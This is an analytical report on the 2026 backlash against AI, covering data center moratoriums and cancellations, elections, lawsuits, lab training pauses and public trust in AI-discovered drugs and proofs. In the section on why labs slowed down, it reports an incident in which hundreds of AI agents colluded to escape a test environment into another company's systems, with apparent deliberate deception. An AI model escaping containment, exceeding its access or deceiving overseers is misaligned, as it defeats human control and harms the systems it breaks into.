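States have been more hesitant. In July 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year pause on environmental permits for large new data centers. The order has delayed nearly one gigawatt of capacity, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, warned in *New York Data Center Moratorium is Bad for the State and America* (2026) that the state would lose jobs, tax revenue and perhaps life-saving inventions. Aton found other governors wary of following New York. But in Republican-governed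 Texas, an audit ordered by Governor Greg Abbott is adding months to the wait for a connection to the electric grid. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* found that legislators had proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states, and that Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban.

Several groups count the data center projects that opponents have stopped, and their totals differ mostly because they count different things. Heatmap's *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026) used press accounts, public records and project announcements to find proposals that developers had canceled after local pushback. Data Center Watch also includes projects that opponents only delayed, so its figures for the same months are three to four times as large. Relae, a climate company, counted 16 projects that community opposition stopped in the third quarter of 2026, up from 7 a year earlier (Johnson,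 *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, 2026).

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | January–March 2026 | Canceled | 20 | $41.7 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Heatmap | July–September 2026 | Canceled | – | $130 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

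All the counts show rapid growth. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026), which uses Heatmap's data, gives 2 cancellations in 2023, 6 in 2024 and 25 in 2025. There were nearly as many in the first three months of 2026 as in all of 2025.

When a developer cancels a project after protests, the protests may not be the reason. The largest cancellation in early 2026 was Project Jarvis, a one-gigawatt data center planned for old farmland in Florida. Its developers promised to build their own water facilities and to set the buildings back far enough that drivers wouldn't see them. The planning board voted against the project in October 2025, and the developers withdrew in February, after Governor Ron DeSantis proposed regulating AI. Opposition was probably decisive in this case, but developers who are also short of money or electricity have an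 incentive to blame local opposition when they cancel.

Relae's figures help with this problem because they separate projects by how they ended. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, reports that local governments formally denied 7 of the 16 projects and ended 4 more with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other 5. Because officials blocked at least 11 of the 16, the developers' finances can't be the whole explanation for those cases.

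The evidence that public opinion caused these refusals is very strong, since in many places the public voted on the question, but the evidence that hostility to AI caused them is much weaker. *American opposition to AI grows* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in a July 2026 Fox News poll, people who opposed data centers gave energy and water as their main reasons, with dislike of AI far below. Reporting on the November votes describes similar concerns. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions electricity costs, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasizes utility bills and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organizers had been fighting over the same issues for years. A developer who paid for its own power and water might therefore win back some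 of these towns even if residents' opinions of AI did not improve.

### How much of the buildout is affected?

Moratoriums on data centers have so far delayed few projects. SemiAnalysis checked projects one by one and found about 21 gigawatts of planned data centers in areas with a moratorium. Only three projects, totaling about 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be late, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The other bans did not cover the project's site, its permits or the period when construction was planned. For example, a moratorium on new permits doesn't affect a developer who already has a permit, and a six-month pause may end before a company planned to break ground.

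SemiAnalysis expected 38 gigawatts of new capacity in 2027, so 2.3 gigawatts would be about 6 percent of a year's additions. If the gigawatt held up in New York is additional, the share is about 9 percent. Davis and Olson cite a higher SemiAnalysis forecast of more than 50 gigawatts, which would make both percentages smaller. But the audit left out a statewide pause in Texas, one of the busiest places for data centers, so the true share could be much larger.

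Cancellations threaten more of the capacity planned for later years. Heatmap valued the projects canceled in the first nine months of 2026 at $260 billion or more. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* reports that 3,146 American projects, worth about $3 trillion, are due to start construction between 2026 and 2030. On those figures, opponents have already stopped about 9 percent of the total by value. Heatmap also found that roughly $1 trillion of projects faced serious local opposition, and that developers had canceled about half of the projects that met opposition in 2026. If developers also canceled half of that $1 trillion, the losses would reach $760 billion, or about a quarter of the $3 trillion planned.

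This rough estimate uses two companies' lists, which may not cover the same projects. It could be too low, because only about 60 percent of projects have disclosed costs. It could also be too high, because developers often consider several sites for one data center, and a town's refusal may rule out only one of them.

The most important unknown is therefore whether canceled projects move elsewhere, and nobody seems to have tracked this. Indirect evidence suggests that many do, or that other projects replace them. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* describes the delays and cancellations as real but "not the whole story". Nearly half of the capacity that SemiAnalysis expects in 2027 is already at an advanced stage of construction. If a company that loses a site in Ohio finds one in another state, the backlash has delayed its project by some months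 and cost it some money. Moving will get harder if refusals continue to spread, though a company could then look abroad.

Data centers are also delayed by problems other than public opposition. As many as half of those due to open worldwide in 2026 could be late, according to a report by the data firm Sightline Climate described in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). The causes included limits on electricity supply and shortages of grid equipment as well as opposition. A moratorium may not further delay a project that already lacks a transformer, and protesters may get too much credit when a data center is late.

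Most of the effect would come after 2027. EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026) describes projects for 2028 and later as more exposed to regulatory risk, and singles out Texas and Georgia. The business writers Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up*, also think the buildout is uncertain from 2028. A shortage of computing capacity then could slow frontier development, deployment or both. A company would have to choose between training its next model and serving its customers. Residents who blocked a data center would have no say in that choice.

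### Elections, bills and lawsuits

Candidates of both parties campaigned against data centers before the November 2026 elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown unseated a Republican senator he had called "the face of data centers". In Michigan, the Republican Senate candidate Mike Rogers supported a one-year moratorium. The two candidates for governor of Pennsylvania accused each other of being too friendly to data centers. The Democratic pollster Anna Greenberg called the movement "bottom up", and a Virginia state legislator told Alexander that her constituents had raised the issue with her first.

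It is less clear that AI changed who won. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Brown may have won because of data centers, but he also ran in a strong year for Democrats, who gained a net 262 state legislative seats. Rike and Buchanan cite an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote. That need not conflict with the finding that AI came last among the things that drove votes, since a voter can have several major reasons.

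The AI industry's political spending didn't protect it. Leading the Future, a group of political committees funded by AI investors and executives, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safeguards on AI. Transformer found that the industry's groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well. This is only modest evidence that voters punished candidates the industry backed, because a group that backs likely winners will look effective in a lopsided election year.

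The new Congress may matter more than the campaign did. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda and lead to hearings and subpoenas. The Alabama Reflector reported in November that Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the House Rules Committee, is among the members urging a national moratorium on new data centers.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the list of traits would cover existing systems. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority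 for the next Congress. Neither ban is law, and either would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. In September, Trump rejected calls for a slowdown.

Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* predicted in May 2025 that as AI's abuses came to light, the public would demand action and politicians would provide it. Congress was then considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a larger bill. The vote is a good example of how unpopularity can block a policy, although governors of both parties who wanted to keep their own powers had also lobbied against the ban. The rest of the prediction has come true mainly outside Congress. In September, for instance, California passed a law that makes the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Such a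 law makes frontier development more visible but does little to slow it.

State and federal officials have also used existing laws. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, following Florida in June. They accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, confirmed that month that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) describes an investigation that began in the summer. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how the company designs its models.

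These cases concern products that people already use, so they would mainly affect deployment. Public opinion probably played some part, because most attorneys general are elected and few could lose votes by suing OpenAI in 2026. But the complaints are based on particular harms, including suicides, and officials might well have acted on those even if the public had liked AI.

On November 12, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a suit asking a San Francisco court to stop five companies from developing more advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity. A judge could rule in their favor without majority public support, but the suit has not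 yet slowed any of the companies.

### Why did the laboratories slow down?

The leading companies held back in the second half of 2026, as the people who most fear AI had been asking them to. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. It then stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company wrote that it now runs such training without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

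Anthropic followed on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making a model's goals match what its developers intend). Anthropic has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the public until it can better filter out misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

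Safety findings best explain OpenAI's September pause, which came straight after a specific failure and ended with a change to what had failed. There had been other warnings. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?* describes an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to break out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, was most worried by what looked like deliberate deception.

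Anthropic's delay is harder to explain, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. But six days earlier, Axios had reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The companies had found those models hard to contain or control in tests. So a general worry about safety could have been enough to cause the delay.

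Public opinion barely changed in the months before the delays, which is some evidence that it didn't cause them. About as many Americans thought AI was moving too fast in late September as in February, while what the laboratories knew about their own models did change. Public hostility may still have made the decisions easier, because a company facing lawsuits, a federal investigation and a newly elected Congress has more to lose from an accident than a popular company does, and more to gain from being seen to be careful. Executives' statements can't show how much hostility mattered, because executives would rather credit their own caution than outside pressure.

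Rivalry mostly discourages delays. The Stanford panelists thought that competition between companies, and between the United States and China, made a simple pause hard to imagine. This competition probably explains why the delays were so short. It could also give a company a reason to announce a delay, if customers prefer a developer that seems safe or if the announcement pressures competitors to do the same, but this is a guess.

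Of the events of 2026, these delays affect frontier development most directly, but the evidence that public hostility caused them is among the weakest. Their effect also seems small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 6 percent of the delay's length.

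Such a low estimate is plausible because AI development continues during the six weeks. Anthropic still does smaller-scale research, so it makes some of the progress it would have made anyway, and its competitors keep working. Suppose Anthropic would have built a model with some dangerous ability by June 1, and a rival would have done so by June 8. A six-week delay moves Anthropic's date to July 13, but the ability still arrives on June 8, only one week later than it would have. The other five weeks don't delay it further unless the rival waits too.

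Rival companies that agree to slow AI development take a legal risk. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exception to antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that public support for a slowdown from the companies' leaders already amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

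## How do people respond to discoveries made by AI?

Most of the backlash so far has been against data centers and the companies behind them. People who dislike AI could also reject its discoveries, and some of the benefits would then be lost. Or the discoveries could win them over, as predicted in the early-backlash argument. The response depends in large part on who needs to accept a discovery, which differed greatly among AI's 2026 results in mathematics, cryptography and medicine.

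### Who had to accept the discoveries of 2026

On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). A day later there was a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that every step follows from the ones before it. People still have to confirm that the Lean version states the theorem they had in mind, but that takes far less time than checking the whole proof. Anyone can run the check and get the same answer, whatever they think of AI, so public trust hardly matters.

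A correct proof adds little to human understanding if mathematicians ignore it, but they don't seem to be ignoring OpenAI's. In November, OpenAI released solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization, the mathematics of finding the best choice under given limits. Huiberts announced them in a post titled *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). Gil Kalai, who had worked on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture for decades, also wrote a post, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026).

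People can accept a result and still dislike how it came about. The Hindustan Times ran a November article headlined *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), which is a complaint about the company, not the proof. There was a similar split among people who solve old ciphers for pleasure, who can agree that the solutions are right and still regret losing the puzzles. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people using AI had cracked most of it since mid-September. The headline of AFP's report on this begins with "Mixed feelings".

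Anybody could check one of AI's discoveries in cryptography, the science of codes that protect information, but hardly anybody is allowed to see some others. In October, Anthropic reported in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) that one of its models had worked out the origin of the "seed" numbers behind some widely used American encryption standards. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the numbers without explanation, and some people suspected it of building in a secret weakness. The model traced them to an ordinary random number generator started from the clock, which makes the suspicion much less plausible. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result.

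The other findings were weaknesses in cryptography, which OpenAI and Anthropic reported to the government. The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. On December 5 the companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favored careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

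The NSA probably asked for a pause because its officials believed the findings and were worried by them. They would hardly have asked for a pause in work whose results they expected to be worthless. The request had little to do with public hostility to AI, and the public couldn't accept or reject the findings because the companies had withheld the details.

A drug needs far more people to cooperate. On September 9, 2026, Insilico Medicine treated the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. Phase 3 is usually the last and largest stage of testing. In an earlier trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 milliliters of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20 (Xu et al., *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, 2025). That is encouraging, but the groups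 were small.

The drug rentosertib depends on volunteers to join its trials, regulators to approve it, doctors to prescribe it and patients to take it, because a proof checker can't verify that a drug works. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. If hostility to AI carries over to AI's discoveries, that hostility could do the most harm in medicine.

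### Where people want AI to help

Many Americans who worry about AI still want it to help develop medicines. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center (2025) asked 5,023 adults how large a role AI should play in ten areas, putting each question to about half of them. The table shows six of these areas. Nearly all the remaining respondents were unsure.

| Area | Big role | Small role | No role |
|---|---|---|---|
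| Forecasting the weather | 35% | 39% | 12% |
| Developing new medicines | 31% | 35% | 18% |
| Providing mental health support | 11% | 34% | 36% |
| Deciding how to govern the country | 4% | 23% | 60% |
| Judging whether two people could fall in love | 3% | 16% | 66% |
| Advising people about their faith in God | 3% | 8% | 73% |

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66 percent of American adults wanted AI to have at least a small role in developing medicines, although half of the adults in the same survey were more concerned than excited about AI. Those shares add up to 116 percent, so at least about 16 percent held both views, and probably many more did. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that people are open to AI when it works on large amounts of data "out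 there", while personal matters such as religion and matchmaking are "a no-fly zone".

Pew also asked people to imagine that a doctor had given them a promising treatment and that they later found out AI had recommended it. Forty-five percent said they would feel worse about what the doctor had told them, 13 percent said they would feel better, and 41 percent said their view wouldn't change. The wording may have exaggerated people's discomfort with AI, because the imagined patient learns about its role only afterward, and some respondents may have been annoyed with the doctor for not mentioning it.

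Choosing a treatment for one person is also different from finding a molecule that might help thousands. Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans, and 63 percent said they would trust only a human provider to adjust their medicines. That is a reason to keep a doctor in charge of prescriptions, but it is weak evidence of whether people mind if AI discovered the medicine.

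People are more comfortable with AI's work when somebody they trust has checked it. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI When Clinicians Still* (2026) describes a study in which an AI system's accuracy mattered most to people, but having a clinician present made them 18.4 percent more likely to choose an AI-assisted visit. Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also raised their confidence. A patient who received rentosertib in a few years would have trial results, a regulator's approval and a doctor's prescription as reassurance. The 66 percent who accept AI in drug development are therefore probably a better guide to how such a patient would react than the 45 percent who would feel worse about an AI's recommendation.

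### What happens when people learn that AI was involved

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments for *The transparency dilemma* (2025), and in all of them, disclosing the use of AI reduced trust in whoever disclosed it, including professors, managers, analysts, artists and investment funds. Trust fell less among people who already liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but it still fell. Schilke and Reimann think this happens because using AI seems less legitimate than doing the job the usual, proper way.

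A later study, *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), found something different. It asked 69 people with a background in machine learning to rate summaries of research papers. The papers' original authors wrote some of the summaries, an AI model wrote others from the full paper, and the model edited the authors' version for the rest. About half of the readers knew which kind they were reading. The others had to guess, and correctly identified only 3 of the 33 AI-written summaries. The table shows the estimated average trust in each kind, on a scale from −2 to 2.

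| Kind of summary | Readers who had to guess | Readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Written by people | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Written by people, edited by AI | 0.28 | 0.83 |

Disclosing how the summaries were written didn't lower trust in any of them, but it changed their ranking. Readers who had to guess trusted the AI-written summaries most, while readers who were told trusted them least, because learning that a person had been involved raised trust a good deal and learning that AI had done all the writing barely changed it. With so few readers, the ranking could be partly chance. All of them had also used AI models, so they don't represent the public well.

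Neither result clearly applies to drugs. A professor who grades essays with AI may seem to be avoiding work that students are paying for, and the students can't easily tell whether the grades are fair. But few people think chemists ought to find molecules by hand, and a trial can show whether a drug works. Akpinar and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Rae in which labeling a text as AI-assisted did not reduce trust in the text, but made its author seem less qualified. If people respond to drugs in a similar way, the label might make them respect the company somewhat less without much changing patients' trust in the drug.

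The experiment closest to this question, reported in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025), used news of actual discoveries. In it, 1,491 American adults each read three short texts, on medicine, language and romantic relationships. A randomly chosen half read about advances in AI, and the other half about advances that did not involve AI. Participants then rated how much they trusted each advance.

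People trusted the AI advances less in all three areas, but the gap was by far the smallest in medicine, at 0.23 standard deviations, compared with 0.75 for language and 1.22 for relationships. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) If the answers followed a bell curve, about 41 percent of those who read about the AI advance in medicine would trust it more than the average reader trusted the other medical advance. For relationships, that share would be 11 percent.

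But the two groups read about different things, so the word "AI" can't account for the whole gap. In medicine, one group read about software that looks for cervical cancer in images, and the other about a treatment for ovarian cancer that was still in preclinical studies. In relationships, one group read about companion chatbots and the other about research on the brain chemistry of love, and many people who are relaxed about AI would find a chatbot romance unappealing. In the medical comparison, readers trusted the AI tool less mainly because it excited them less and seemed less beneficial, while fear explained very little. That is encouraging, because it should be easier to excite people about a treatment that works than to talk them out of a fear.

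Patients may also mind the use of AI less when a person checks its work. *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Creating Clinical Research* (Edwards, Entwisle and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,010 patients in the United States and Europe in March 2024 about the documents that explain clinical trials. 86 percent would have some or a lot of trust in a document that people had written without AI. The share was 43 percent for a document that AI had written and nobody had reviewed, and 75 percent if a person had reviewed it. Human review therefore closed about three quarters of the gap.

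### Would people take a drug that AI designed?

Nobody seems to have run the most informative experiment, which would be to offer people the same drug with the same trial results and tell a random half of them that AI designed it. The polls that come closest have serious flaws.

In June 2026, researchers at the University of Cambridge announced that an AI-designed coronavirus vaccine had passed its first safety trial in people. Echo Group's *AI Vaccine Trust Gap* (2026) reports a survey of 188 American adults in the following days. Asked whether they would take such a vaccine if it passed all its safety trials, 33 percent said yes, 33 percent weren't sure and 23 percent preferred vaccines developed in the traditional way. One respondent mentioned the mistakes chatbots make and added, "I would not trust or put that stuff in my body." For that person, at least, a bad opinion of chatbots had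 carried over to a vaccine, though the two have little in common.

Echo Group sells surveys, and this one was small and not nationally representative. Worse, the company didn't ask how many people would take a new vaccine designed without AI. Americans disagree strongly about vaccines, so some of the 67 percent who didn't say yes may have been hesitant about the vaccine itself rather than AI's role in designing it.

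In another American survey, by the consultancy Customertimes, a third of people were unsure about medication developed with AI's help and 15 percent opposed it on ethical grounds, according to TechInformed. The article also says that 57 percent were unsure in Britain, but this appears to be a mistake. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Survey*, the 57 percent were worried that AI was entering personalized medicine too quickly for people to get the training they needed to use it safely, a worry someone could easily have and still take the medicine.

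Even people who like AI want to know if it helped to make their medicine. Sacred Heart University's *Healthcare and AI Poll* (2025) surveyed 1,500 Americans who had used generative AI in the past year, 68 percent of whom had a positive view of it. Even so, 86 percent agreed that patients have a right to know whether AI helped to develop a drug they are prescribed, and 83 percent agreed that patients should be able to opt out of AI-driven care. Respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, and many of those who want the right to opt out would presumably never use it.

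The best evidence on how people treat an unfamiliar kind of medicine comes from the Covid pandemic. Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines give the body's cells instructions for making a harmless piece of the virus, and before 2020 no regulator had approved one for general use. For *Assessing the impact of novelty and conformity on hesitancy towards COVID-19 vaccines*, Leong, Jin and colleagues (2022) surveyed 35,173 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, India and Brazil, in February and March 2021. They asked some people, chosen at random, about an mRNA vaccine and the rest about a conventional one. In the mRNA group, 52.7 percent said they were very likely to accept the vaccine, compared with 58.7 percent in the conventional group, so novelty lowered the share by 6 percentage points.

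Other people's choices mattered more. The researchers asked again, telling each person to suppose that a certain share of their country had already had the vaccine. If nobody had, 31.7 percent were very likely to accept the mRNA vaccine. The figure rose to 49.6 percent if 20 percent had, and then more slowly, to 57.3 percent if 80 percent had. The conventional vaccine stayed about 3 points ahead throughout.

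If AI-designed drugs follow this pattern, the first patients will matter a great deal, and a modest distrust of the method may persist without stopping many people from taking the drugs. But these answers were about hypothetical situations, and AI may provoke stronger feelings than mRNA did in early 2021. Widespread use also did not protect mRNA technology from its political opponents. Most vaccinated Americans took mRNA vaccines, and hundreds of millions of doses were given, but in August 2025 the US health department, under a secretary who had long campaigned against vaccines, canceled 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million.

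### The worry that people will opt out

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He also worried about what he called the opt-out problem, in which some people might refuse AI's benefits much as some refuse vaccines. He feared a vicious circle in which the people who most needed help with their decisions would reject the technology that could provide it and fall further and further behind.

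Amodei thought it would be wrong to force anyone, and hoped that a better public understanding of science would help. The research on nanotechnology and values gives some reason to doubt that it would. But he also took comfort from history, where he found anti-technology movements to be "more bark than bite". He argued that most people end up adopting new medicines and consumer products when the choice is their own, and that the technologies opposition has really held back, such as nuclear power, depended on collective political decisions.

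That distinction is useful, and the evidence on IVF and GM crops mostly supports it. But Amodei runs a company that sells AI, and he makes refusal sound more foolish than it often is. Someone who waits a few years to see how a new drug affects other people is being careful, and may lose little by waiting. Wiblin also pointed out to Yam that people can't opt out of losing a job to AI. Refusing an AI-designed drug may therefore be one of the few ways they can say no to AI.

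The public largely doesn't share Amodei's worry. In Pew's 2025 survey, 21 percent were extremely or very concerned that people would miss chances to improve their lives by being too reluctant to use AI, while 51 percent had that level of concern about AI making people less able to do things on their own.

Distrust could cancel out the time that AI saves. In a hypothetical case, a drug takes 4 years to discover, 7 to test and 4 to come into general use after approval, for a total of 15 years. If AI cuts discovery to 1 year, the total falls to 12. If distrust then adds 3 years to testing and uptake, the total returns to 15.

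If those 3 years are a delay in testing, they affect everyone, including people who would gladly take the drug, whereas a delay in uptake mostly affects people who hesitate or whose doctors do.

| Invented case | Finding | Testing | Uptake | Drug available | In general use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 4 years | 7 years | 4 years | Year 11 | Year 15 |
| With AI, no distrust | 1 year | 7 years | 4 years | Year 8 | Year 12 |
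| With AI, distrust slows testing | 1 year | 10 years | 4 years | Year 11 | Year 15 |
| With AI, distrust slows uptake | 1 year | 7 years | 7 years | Year 8 | Year 15 |

In the last row, a willing patient still gets the drug three years sooner than without AI. In the row above it, nobody does.

Distrust may not slow testing by that much. A trial that needs 600 volunteers and recruits 25 a month takes 24 months to fill. To add even two years, distrust would have to drive away half of the people who would otherwise have joined. Leong and colleagues found a far smaller penalty for mRNA vaccines, with about 10 percent fewer people very likely to accept them (52.7 percent instead of 58.7). If the trial lost 10 percent of its volunteers, recruitment would take less than three months longer.

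Patients may be more receptive to AI's discoveries than the general public. Fisher, the head of Unlearn, a company that uses AI models in clinical trials, told TechInformed that people usually join trials because they want experimental treatments, and that he met more skepticism from drug companies than from patients. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but his point is plausible for a disease like the one rentosertib is meant to treat. That disease is often fatal within a few years of diagnosis, and existing drugs slow it but don't cure it.

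Doctors could cause longer delays, since one doctor who won't prescribe a drug affects many patients. *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription* surveyed 2,708 Chinese physicians and found that 78 percent were open to using AI that prescribes drugs, which is a bolder step than prescribing a drug that AI designed. Those who already used medical AI a lot were the most optimistic, but as with chatbots, the optimists may have been the first to try it. Chinese opinion of AI is also unusually favorable, so American doctors could be more cautious.

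On present evidence, three lost years looks like a pessimistic assumption, but a scandal could make it realistic. If an AI-designed drug caused serious harm that its trials had missed, patients and doctors might start to avoid other AI-designed drugs that were safe.

### Have the discoveries made people like AI more?

No poll seems to have asked people the same questions about AI just before and just after a famous AI discovery. The major proofs of October and November 2026 are too recent to show up in the long-running surveys, most of which had already finished for the year.

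An earlier success allows a rough comparison. In October 2024, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, concern about AI barely changed between August 2024 and June 2025, and the share of Americans who were mainly excited stayed at about one in ten. The share who had heard a lot about AI rose from 40 to 47 percent. The prize may have made some people more favorable to AI while other news had the opposite effect, but the surveys show no large overall gain.

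Most people may not think of science when they think about AI. Pew asked some of the 25 percent who rated AI's benefits to society as high to explain why in their own words. Of those asked, only 13 percent mentioned health, medicine or scientific research, while 41 percent mentioned efficiency. If so few people who see high benefits in AI think first of its discoveries, its critics are unlikely to give it much credit for them.

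If a company advertises that AI designed its drug, some patients may trust the drug less, but if it keeps quiet, AI gets no credit when they recover. Keeping quiet is also risky. Schilke and Reimann found that people lost more trust when somebody else exposed the use of AI than when the user admitted it. Most patients say they want to know, so disclosing AI's role is probably safer as well as more honest. But the benefits of AI could easily spread for years before they improved its reputation much, which would give its opponents more time than proponents of the early-backlash argument assume.

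Some discoveries may add to people's unease about AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligent AI to be most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel gave AI's rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast could accept that its proofs are correct and, because of them, want it to slow down even more.

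## What could a backlash cost, and could it defeat its own purpose?

The fifth premise of the early-backlash argument is that restraint is worth what it costs. People who fear AI and people who hope for cures disagree about this more than about anything else, though both often expect AI to become extremely powerful. A simple rule helps to show where they part. Restraint is worth it if

cut in the chance of disaster × loss in a disaster > years of delay × yearly benefit

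Suppose a backlash delays AI by one year, and safety research during that year cuts the chance that AI kills everyone by half a percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 40 million lives on average (0.005 × 8 billion), although in most possible futures the year makes no difference and in a few it saves everybody. If AI-developed medicine would have saved 2 million people a year, the delay leads to 2 million deaths, far fewer than the 40 million lives it saves on average. The losses and gains would be equal if the research cut the risk by only 0.025 percentage points, or one chance in 4,000.

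These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure such a small change in the chance of extinction. Someone who already favors a moratorium can assume a reduction in risk large enough to justify it. The rule is more useful for showing that the answer depends on what a backlash slows. If hospitals do without AI while laboratories keep training stronger models, the risk doesn't fall and patients still lose the medicine.

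| Invented case | Change in extinction risk | Lives saved by lower risk | Lives lost to delay | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier development and medicine both slow for a year | −0.5 points | 40 million | 2 million | +38 million |
| Only diffusion slows | None | 0 | 2 million | −2 million |
| Frontier work moves to a less careful developer | +0.1 points | −8 million | 2 million | −10 million |
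| Both slow, and AI would have ended all deaths | −0.5 points | 40 million | 62 million | −22 million |

The table covers only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and anyone who counts them will accept a much longer delay for a much smaller cut in risk. The case for restraint would also be stronger if restraint prevented job losses and surveillance. But AI might help stop a pandemic or a war, and delay would then leave people exposed to those dangers for longer.

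### How much would people lose by waiting?

Reason's *The Coming Techlash Could Kill AI Innovation Before It Helps Anyone* focuses on benefits that depend on the public's cooperation. An AI tutor can identify where students struggle only if families and teachers trust it with their learning records. A diagnostic system can bring expert care to a rural clinic only if the clinic's staff will use it. Software that adjusts traffic signals works better when drivers share their locations. One group's refusal can also deprive others who wanted the tool, as when a school district's ban covers every child.

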